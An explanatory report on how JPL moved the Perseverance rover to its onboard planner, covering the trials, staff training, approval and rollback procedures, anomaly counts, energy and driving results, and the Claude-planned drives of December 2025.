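The first trial lasted about half an hour and used dummy activities that did not operate any of the rover's mechanisms. OBP built a schedule, started activities early and late, and stopped ones that ran too long. Operators also tested switching off an OBP plan, so before OBP controlled anything important, they had evidence from Mars that they could take back control. Chien describes Perseverance as a one-of-a-kind asset worth several billion dollars, which explains why the first trial was so short.

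The second trial again used dummy activities, but OBP now had to put the rover to sleep, wake it up and work around radio contacts. It also heated some devices, both while the rover was awake and while it slept. A mistake could have been more serious than in the first trial, because a rover that is asleep at the wrong time can miss a contact, and heaters use energy even when the activity they serve is a dummy.

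In the third trial, OBP controlled the rover for a whole sol and ran real engineering and science activities. According to Waldram, all three trials succeeded.

The trials showed more about OBP than about the people who would use it, because specialists had prepared the plans well in advance and the operations team then fitted them into its usual process. Nobody had yet written an OBP plan for Mars during an ordinary shift, using data that had arrived that morning.

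### Persuading and training the staff

Scientists were also wary. Moffi and colleagues mention a concern that the new system would harm the science and shift attention to debugging it or discovering its unexpected behaviour. From February to May 2023 the Simple Planner team met the instrument teams every week to work out how each instrument would operate under OBP and whether the scientists would still get the observations they wanted.

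Waldram reports that the team told scientists Simple Planner could change when activities happened, but scientists would still choose the activities and set the times when they were allowed. The team also said that the planner would not make the science worse, and that the energy savings would matter more as the rover's generator weakened. The assurance about timing was accurate only if scientists wrote down their time limits, because OBP would treat any time they had not excluded as acceptable.

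In July 2023 JPL taught a course called flight school, with seven sessions and more than ten hours of material. Its subjects included the basics of Simple Planner, planning, analyzing returned data and handling anomalies. Over 150 members of the mission took part, and Chien writes that they had completed it before OBP took control. The team recorded the sessions for later staff.

The operations team also held tabletop exercises, in which it practised planning with the ground scheduling tools but without running the flight software.

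| Date in 2023 | What the team practised |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Writing constraints for three kinds of plan |
| 15 June | Turning a look-ahead plan into a three-sol plan with most of the instruments |
| 22 June | Acceptance tests of the ground software |
| 29 June | Coordination between the person leading the plan and the instrument teams |
| 10 August | Switching from OBP to master sequences and back |
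| 7 September | Planning a sol for collecting a sample |
| 7 September | Turning an OBP plan into command sequences |

A tabletop exercise could reveal that two roles each expected the other to write a constraint, which no test of the flight software would have shown. But nothing ran the plan during the exercise, so planners could not learn from it whether the rover would do what they intended.

### The readiness test, August 2023

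From 2 to 14 August 2023, JPL brought the people, the tools and the rover's twin together in an operational readiness test. Staff worked in the usual facilities, with realistic shifts and procedures. They planned one sol, ran the plan on the twin, and used the data it returned to plan the next. It was unusual to hold such a test while a mission was operating. The same people were also operating the rover on Mars, so they did some of the test planning on their days off.

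Waldram lists 19 objectives. Six were about processes, such as converting the plan into a file for the rover and reading the returned data with the new tools. Another six were about training, such as using the same terms across teams and producing each team's part of the plan on time. The remaining seven covered OBP's behaviour on the twin, including heating during sleep and a case with PIXL, an X-ray instrument on the arm, in which one activity depended on another still in progress.

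The team met 18 of the 19 and partly met the other, which covered heating across a handover, the moment when one plan replaces another. A handover to another OBP plan worked, as did a handover while the rover was awake.

Waldram does not say what was missing, but this case would be hard to handle. Suppose the old plan has started warming a motor for an activity in the new plan. The new plan has to account for that heating and include only as much more as the motor needs. Planning for a cold motor wastes energy, while planning for a warm one may leave the activity waiting when the controller checks the temperature. Most earlier tests of a single plan would not have exposed the problem.

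After the test, the mission still lacked complete evidence on the part of OBP that had caused several of the critical anomalies. Waldram does not record whether the team repeated the objective before OBP took control less than two months later. Neither he nor Reich and Chien describe a rule requiring every objective to be met. The EO-1 agreement, by contrast, had required five successes in each of four experiments.

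### The last weeks and a specialist on shift

On 25 August the mission began constraint-based planning, in which operators specify the conditions and time windows for activities. The rover ran on master sequences until 5 October, so staff could practise on real plans without giving OBP control. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the planning tool supported constraints in both modes partly for this reason. A badly chosen constraint in September could produce a poor plan, but people on the ground would see it before it went to Mars.

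JPL also created a temporary role, the OBP Chair, for both the planning shift and the analysis of returned data. The Chair knew how OBP scheduled activities, helped the team write constraints and checked the new files. After each plan, the Chair produced a record of what the rover had done, which the planners needed because the rover no longer followed a timeline they had written. Some Chairs came from the test campaign, including Parjan, who worked as a tester.

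Waldram says having an expert in the room helped staff whose training had not covered everything. It also meant the first months under OBP would not show how well the ordinary team could manage alone. Hazelrig and colleagues rate Simple Planner's open risk as highest at rollout, because master sequences had been used for decades, including two and a half years on Perseverance. The Chairs stayed for about six months, and then other engineers took over their duties.

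## Perseverance: daily approval, conditions for going back, and results

Perseverance's operators still end each planning shift by approving what they send to the rover. Since 5 October 2023 they have approved a plan file, the command sequences it starts, and a simulation of how the day will probably go. The onboard planner (OBP) then works out the actual timeline on Mars.

### What the team checks in a shift

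The ground team's shift starts with a review of what the rover has already done. OBP sends down a record of what ran and when, along with its current schedule for the rest of the plan. Connell and colleagues describe a ground program that writes these times into a copy of the plan. Staff use the copy to see what happened, estimate the rover's power use, and set the starting point for the next simulation.

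The team then chooses new activities and sets limits on each one. It can define a time window by the Martian clock or relative to another event. The narrowest window is a single start time, which the team calls a pin. Operators can therefore pin one activity and let OBP schedule the rest of the sol.

A scheduler on the ground turns these limits into a timeline. It uses the same basic algorithms as OBP, so its timeline is a reasonable forecast of what the rover will do. When it cannot fit an activity in, another tool shows the steps it took and why it left the activity out, so the team can widen a window or remove something before uplink. Without that tool, the team might not learn of the problem until the data came back.

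Staff write and check the sequences much as they did before, and this work was never very automated. Hazelrig and colleagues report that when Perseverance landed, software could check only about 60 of the mission's roughly 800 flight rules, so people did most of the checking.

The last big check is a run through SSim, a simulator built from modules of the rover's flight software. SSim takes its starting state from telemetry and checks that the plan file is valid. It then builds a schedule and simulates the sol, including when OBP would reschedule. People review the output and approve the load.

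### One simulated sol instead of many

The team first had a more ambitious check in mind, which Hazelrig and colleagues call simulating "the multiverse". Operators would have simulated many ways the sol could go and changed the plan to prevent the bad ones before approving it. The team later decided to simulate the most likely course of the sol, approve the plan, and deal with problems if they came up.

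A plan with about 16 rescheduling points can in theory unfold in tens of thousands of ways. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that most of these are ruled out in the rover's ordinary work because operators limit how complex a plan can be, which activities can overlap, when science can run and which activities must come first.

Operators' limits can greatly reduce the number of orders in which OBP could run a sol's activities. Suppose a plan has six activities that must run one at a time. Without any limits, OBP could put them in 720 different orders. If operators require remote science before the drive, and the drive before pictures of the new location, 120 remain. If they also allow a sky measurement only in the evening, after the windows for everything else have closed, 20 remain. If they also allow an instrument check only at the very start, four remain. These four differ only in when the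 rover films dust devils, so an operator can think through them without simulating each one.

The rover's hardware and the way operators use it also help. Most of the cameras work in daylight. Three instruments share the mast and its heating, and three others share the end of the arm. The mast cannot be used while the arm is placing an instrument. Operators do not plan blind drives at midnight or let one plan branch into different kinds of sol.

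Lack of time must have been another reason against the multiverse, although Hazelrig and colleagues do not mention it. The mission was aiming for a five-hour planning shift, and someone would have had to read the results of every extra simulation.

A single simulation leaves several things unchecked. SSim cannot predict exactly how long each activity will take, so OBP reschedules at different moments on Mars than in the simulation. The simulation also relies on a predicted starting battery charge and predicted temperatures. If the temperature predictions for a motor are wrong, the simulation will contain the same error. This gap is significant because several of the most serious faults in testing involved heating.

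The simulation can also hide a missing constraint. If the dust-devil movie comes after the drive in the simulated sol, the ground team may not notice that the plan does not require that order, and on Mars OBP could run the movie first. The rover's protections would not catch this mistake, because it does not endanger the rover.

### Written conditions for going back

For the rollout, the team listed the conditions for returning to master sequences. Hazelrig and colleagues reproduce the list, which includes both fixed numbers and matters of judgement.

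| Concern | What the team wrote |
|---|---|
| Shift length on the first day | Ten hours was acceptable if the problems looked like one-off effects of the change |
| Later plans for one sol | 8 to 8.5 hours counted as long, and several in a row would prompt a reassessment |
| Later plans for several sols | Nine hours or more counted as long |
| Workarounds | Too many in total, with no fixed number |
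| Command validation | A fault in SSim that left a gap in the checking of commands |
| Heating on Mars | Almost any odd behaviour would probably mean going back |

A reassessment did not have to end in a return. The team would first work out whether one process was causing the delay or many small problems had piled up. It could also simplify the plans for a while. For the three-sol weekend plan, which it wrote on Friday, the team had to decide earlier, by Thursday, whether to use OBP.

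Workarounds are the extra steps people take when a tool does not yet do what it should. The team proposed multiplying each workaround's complexity by its duration and adding up the results for each role, then for the whole shift. A role with two workarounds, rated 2 and 3 for complexity and lasting 10 and 20 minutes, would score 80. The list calls this score "role pain" and gives no maximum.

In one later example, the team had again allowed SuperCam, an instrument on the mast, to take a certain kind of picture around relay contacts. The planning tool's automatic rules would not reflect the change for one or two months, so operators had to override them by hand until then.

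The condition on command validation covered the simulation that operators relied on when they approved a plan. In the team's example, if SSim handled OBP's considered set differently from the rover, operators could approve a plan based on a simulation that did not apply.

Heating had by far the lowest threshold for going back. The team wrote that it would probably go back if heating "even so much as looks at us weirdly". Being strict made sense because heating across the handover between two plans was the only objective the team had not fully met in its readiness test two months earlier, and the simulation depended entirely on predicted temperatures.

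Most of the conditions concern people on the ground, and none limits how many activities OBP could drop or delay. Even if the rover had run every activity perfectly, the team could have gone back to master sequences because operators were working nine-hour days. The team may have felt that testing had resolved most questions about the software, but that nobody knew how ordinary staff would cope with it week after week.

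The team also wanted to avoid using both methods regularly. According to Waldram, if OBP had been unable to handle some ordinary kind of sol, the mission would have had to maintain ground tools and train staff for both methods indefinitely, and each switch between them could have led to a wrong command. The team therefore looked for routine tasks that OBP could not handle and aimed for solutions that were good enough, even if not the best.

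### When the rover did go back

The rover has returned to master sequences, but its operators say this was never because OBP had failed. Waldram listed solar conjunction and a flight software update as exceptions to OBP's continuous use as of March 2025. At conjunction, the Sun lies almost between Earth and Mars and disturbs the radio link, so ground teams stop sending commands for a while. A plan for that period has to run much longer than usual without a replacement, which may be why the team preferred a fixed sequence.

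Hazelrig and colleagues add that operators have to plan with master sequences when the rover has put itself in safe mode or when engineers are installing new flight software. According to both accounts, the team had not gone back to master sequences for ordinary planning. Neither gives the date of any return from safe mode, so it is unclear how often operators have needed master sequences since October 2023.

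In September 2025, Chien counted "zero returns" apart from conjunction. That count leaves out the software update on Waldram's list. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover moved to another new version of its flight software in the first week of August 2025. Chien was probably counting only returns caused by problems with OBP.

Between 5 October 2023 and 29 January 2025, OBP plans covered 429 of roughly 469 sols. The other 40 or so would include conjunction and the software update, and may also include part of the twelve days from 8 January 2025 when wildfires near JPL stopped the mission's operations. From then to 25 September 2025, OBP plans covered 227 of about 233 sols. These published totals leave little room for a long unreported return to master sequences in the first period, and none in the second.

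### The record to December 2025

Waldram and Chien give totals for two dates in 2025. Chien later gave rounded totals for December in the summary of a talk scheduled for October 2026.

| | 29 January 2025 | 25 September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | Over 400 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 | Over 700 |
| Scheduling runs | 6,917 | 10,688 | Not given |
| Activities carried out | 7,810 | 11,864 | Over 12,000 |
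| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | Over 20 km |
| Images | Over 70,000 | Over 105,000 | Over 100,000 |
| Rock cores | 4 | 8 | More than 10 |

The rates hardly changed. OBP still made about 16 schedules a sol, the same average given in the December summary, and the rover carried out about 18 activities a sol over both periods.

The totals are good evidence that the software is dependable enough for daily use. They are much weaker evidence that it schedules well, because a rover on master sequences would also have driven many kilometres and taken thousands of pictures in that time.

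### The 25 anomaly reports

JPL's staff file a formal report when something unexpected happens on a mission. Waldram counted 159 such reports for Perseverance between October 2023 and March 2025, 25 of them related to Simple Planner. He defined "related" broadly, to include anything new in operations since the change.

In six of the 25, an activity failed. Waldram divides the causes as follows, using halves because one failure had two causes:

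- *Heating constraints, 3.5.* The ground team has to tell OBP how long each device takes to warm up. New scripts produce this information, but people still have to review it by hand, and they sometimes make mistakes.
- *OBP's flight software, 1.5.* In one case OBP did not schedule an activity, and the software was only partly to blame. In the other, operators activated a plan in an unusual way, through a relay orbiter, and a flaw in the software made the rover reject the plan file.
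- *A ground process, 1.* One failure came from the way people used a ground tool.

Many of the other reports were less serious. Sometimes OBP did not run an activity at the expected time but found room for it later. Other reports came from power models that disagreed, or from ground software that had the wrong rules about which activities could overlap. Some described quirks the team accepted. Far more reports concerned problems people caught on the ground, including in SSim, than problems on the rover. None kept the team from using OBP for the next plan.

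On EO-1, too, engineers counted about 25 anomalies in the early period, and errors in the planner's model of the satellite were the most common type. The counts are not comparable, because the missions used different criteria for what to include, but the pattern is similar. OBP's scheduling code caused few of the failures, and more came from the information people gave it about the rover. People also have to keep updating that information, because temperatures change with the season and the hardware ages.

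The total does not show whether OBP made the mission more or less reliable, since Waldram gives no count of the anomalies that master sequences caused in an earlier period of the same length. The most useful comparison is of failures caused by cold motors. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025) found in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that activities run under master sequences failed eight times between sols 142 and 777 because a motor was still too cold when its heating was supposed to end. OBP waits until the motor is warm, which has largely eliminated the problem.

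On sol 1250, close to the coldest time of year, a heating zone on the arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than models or earlier experience had suggested. A master sequence would have started the arm anyway, and the activity would have failed. OBP delayed the arm activity until the zone was warm, and the windows operators had set were wide enough for both it and a later drive to go ahead. This saved the team two rounds of recovery planning.

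Hazelrig and colleagues write that new kinds of failure can shake the confidence of experienced operators, because the cause is less obvious than a wrong command and the way back to normal is less clear. Heating is again the worst case. OBP's designers had to work around limits in the hardware and existing software, and these workarounds sometimes used up all the margin without operators being able to see it. The rover could then seem to be disobeying the laws of physics. Hazelrig and colleagues think people tolerate this only because the benefits are large. By March 2025 they rated the risk of using OBP as no higher than that of master sequences.

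### Energy that the rover saved and could not use

OBP was mainly meant to save energy, and Verma and colleagues have the best measurements of how much it saved. In its first year, it saved about ten percent of the energy the rover's generator produced. That was more than 20 percent of the energy operators could allocate after powering the basic electronics, the radio contacts and the heaters that keep the rover alive.

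OBP saved about ten watt-hours for every 100 from the generator, but about five of those went to waste because the battery was full or nearly full. The wasted energy was more than twice what Perseverance used for all its driving in the same period.

A loss of half the savings is well above the 20 percent loss that Parjan and Gaines reported for the first few months. The two figures may measure different things, but the higher one covers a full year and is probably more representative.

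The cause was mostly on the ground, where operators plan with a power model that expects the battery to drain further than it does, so they leave out activities the rover had enough energy for. Over the year, the battery's lowest charge was more than 12 percent above the minimum that operators would have accepted. Verma and colleagues equate this with almost two hours of driving, or more than 200 metres. On weekend plans, the gap between predicted and actual charge often reached 30 percent or more by the third sol. Of the 45 weekend plans the team wrote through September 2024, 35 ended with the battery over 90 percent full and only one ended below 80 percent. A rover that starts the week with a full battery will waste some of its energy savings that week, especially if an activity fails.

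Mission staff were using three different power models, and by March 2025 they had still not reconciled them, according to Hazelrig and colleagues. The rover's slow processor also limits how detailed the onboard calculation can be, which removes margin that operators expect to have. Waldram lists three ways to use more of the energy:

1. Reconcile the models, so that operators can plan closer to the real limit.
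2. Add more optional activities.
3. Let the battery fall further, because an emptier battery has more room to store energy.

Verma and colleagues would also like a long drive to continue until the battery's actual charge reaches the limit, instead of ending after a time that operators calculated from a predicted charge. They estimate that a weekend plan could then include much more than a kilometre of driving. By September 2024, operators had tried only one weekend plan of the kind the designers had imagined. That plan, on sol 1003, called for nearly 800 metres of driving over two sols, but the drive failed on the first sol, before the rover had begun to steer itself.

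### Samples, drives and optional activities

Some people at JPL had thought collecting samples was too complex and risky for the team ever to do under OBP. The team tried it about a week after the change.

The first two attempts failed on sols 942 and 947, after which OBP saved energy by switching the rover off early. Both faults involved sensors that measure a motor's position, and engineers later relaxed the limits that had triggered the faults. The third attempt succeeded in a three-sol plan that began on sol 949 and had room for a drive of more than 300 metres.

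Verma and colleagues reconstructed what would probably have happened under master sequences, basing each step on a known energy cost. The rover would have needed a sol to recharge after the first fault, so the second attempt would have moved to the weekend. After that attempt failed, the team would have needed three more rounds of weekday planning to reach the same point.

On sol 1215, during a three-sol plan under OBP, the rover collected a sample called Sapphire Canyon from a rock named Cheyava Falls. In September 2025 NASA announced that the sample contains potential signs of ancient life. Chien lists this among the discoveries made under OBP and notes that the supporting measurements were also made under OBP plans. People chose the rock and decided to drill it, so OBP can have contributed at most the time and energy to do the work sooner.

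The effect on driving was useful but modest. Nearly all the drives in which the rover steered itself started earlier than they would have under a master sequence. Verma and colleagues put the gain at tens of metres for an average drive, 75 metres at most, and nearly 800 metres in total between October 2023 and September 2024. For two months of that period, the terrain was too difficult for the rover's navigation software, so the rover could not have used extra driving time in the same way.

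Operators also learned to help OBP start drives sooner. On sols 1002 and 1226, they ended a drive by turning the rover so that the morning sun would warm its wheel motors, which then needed less heating before the next drive.

Perseverance drove a record 411.7 metres in one sol on 19 June 2025, beating the 347.7 metres it drove under a master sequence in April 2023. Maimone and colleagues credit the operations team, which arranged for the drive to start as soon as the motors were warm and continue as late as possible. OBP's flexible start times suit this approach, but the team also planned around the Sun's position and the slope of the ground, so the record does not measure how much the planner added.

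In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols up to September 2025, Chien found that the rover had completed 96 percent of its optional activities, which added about 7.7 percent to the activities that operators had requested directly. A scientist was pleased that one of them, a movie of dust devils, ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

A completion rate of 96 percent also suggests that operators could have requested more activities, because OBP would have to leave out optional ones fairly often if it were using all the spare time and energy. This fits the battery evidence that the ground team was still planning too cautiously.

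### Shorter shifts

Planning under OBP did not lead to the long days the team had prepared for. Waldram reports that shifts averaged 6.5 hours by early 2025. Hazelrig and colleagues report an average below six hours for single-sol plans and say that shifts had become an hour shorter since the rollout. For comparison, Curiosity's team was working to a seven-hour schedule in 2020. Perseverance's team has not reached the five-hour shifts the mission wanted from the start.

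Constraints probably save some time, because an instrument team can state when its observation may run instead of evaluating each start time the planners propose. But the team was gaining experience and improving its ground software throughout the period, so it is hard to say how much of the hour came from OBP. Maimone and colleagues report that the robotic operations team also lost 25 members between September 2024 and December 2025, and because of budget cuts, the mission replaced only 40 percent of the lost staff. Shorter shifts would have been more valuable with fewer staff, though none of these accounts measures how the two were related.

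### Who measured the results

Almost all this evidence comes from JPL, and much of it from people who built OBP or worked to get it adopted. The slides by Waldram, Hazelrig and Chien are from talks by project members, and Chien calls the analysis behind his 96 percent figure informal. Verma and colleagues write as users of the planner, though one of them, Stephen Kuhn, also helped to develop and test it. Their account is more credible because it includes the result least favorable to the planner, that half of the savings were wasted.

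Newer accounts have done little to change this. In *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026), Chien, Francis and Gaines, who all worked on the planner, credit it with reducing wasted time and energy. The closest thing to outside coverage is Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026), which reports a paper's finding that the update raised the rover's science productivity by more than ten percent. The magazine is independent of JPL, but it repeats the paper's figure rather than checking it.

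The figure is plausible, given the energy savings and the extra optional activities, but any such percentage depends on an estimate of what Perseverance would have done without OBP. This is fairly easy to estimate for a single drive, because engineers can compare the real start time with the one in the ground plan. It is much harder over a year, because a drive that ends 50 metres further on can change the next target, the next plan and the route after that. Verma and colleagues write that such alternative histories are nearly impossible to project accurately. An outside reviewer would face the same difficulty, but could at least examine the logs and choose the comparison without a stake in the result.

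### Drives planned by generative AI in December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025 (sols 1707 and 1709), Perseverance drove along routes that Claude, Anthropic's generative AI model, had planned on Earth. According to NASA, for 28 years human drivers had studied the terrain and sketched each route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Claude did this work for the two drives.

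According to NASA, engineers ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending the commands to Mars. Anthropic says the simulation was meant to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards along the way, and that the route held up well apart from some changes.

This is close to the ordinary way of approving a plan. The AI drew the route, but engineers could check and change every waypoint, simulate the drive before sending it, and decide whether to use it. Nobody can inspect OBP's output before it runs. The two systems probably worked together on these drives, since OBP was running the mission's ordinary plans by then. If so, the engineers approved the AI's route in advance, but OBP decided exactly when the rover set off.

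A bad route is also easier to catch than a bad schedule. An experienced driver can compare the waypoints with pictures of the ground, and the waypoints do not change after approval, although the rover's navigation software may still steer around a rock between them. OBP keeps changing its schedule after the team approves the plan file, in response to later temperatures and delays.

Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate using Claude this way will halve their route-planning time. They made the estimate after only two drives, and the time saved would depend on how much checking they continue to do.
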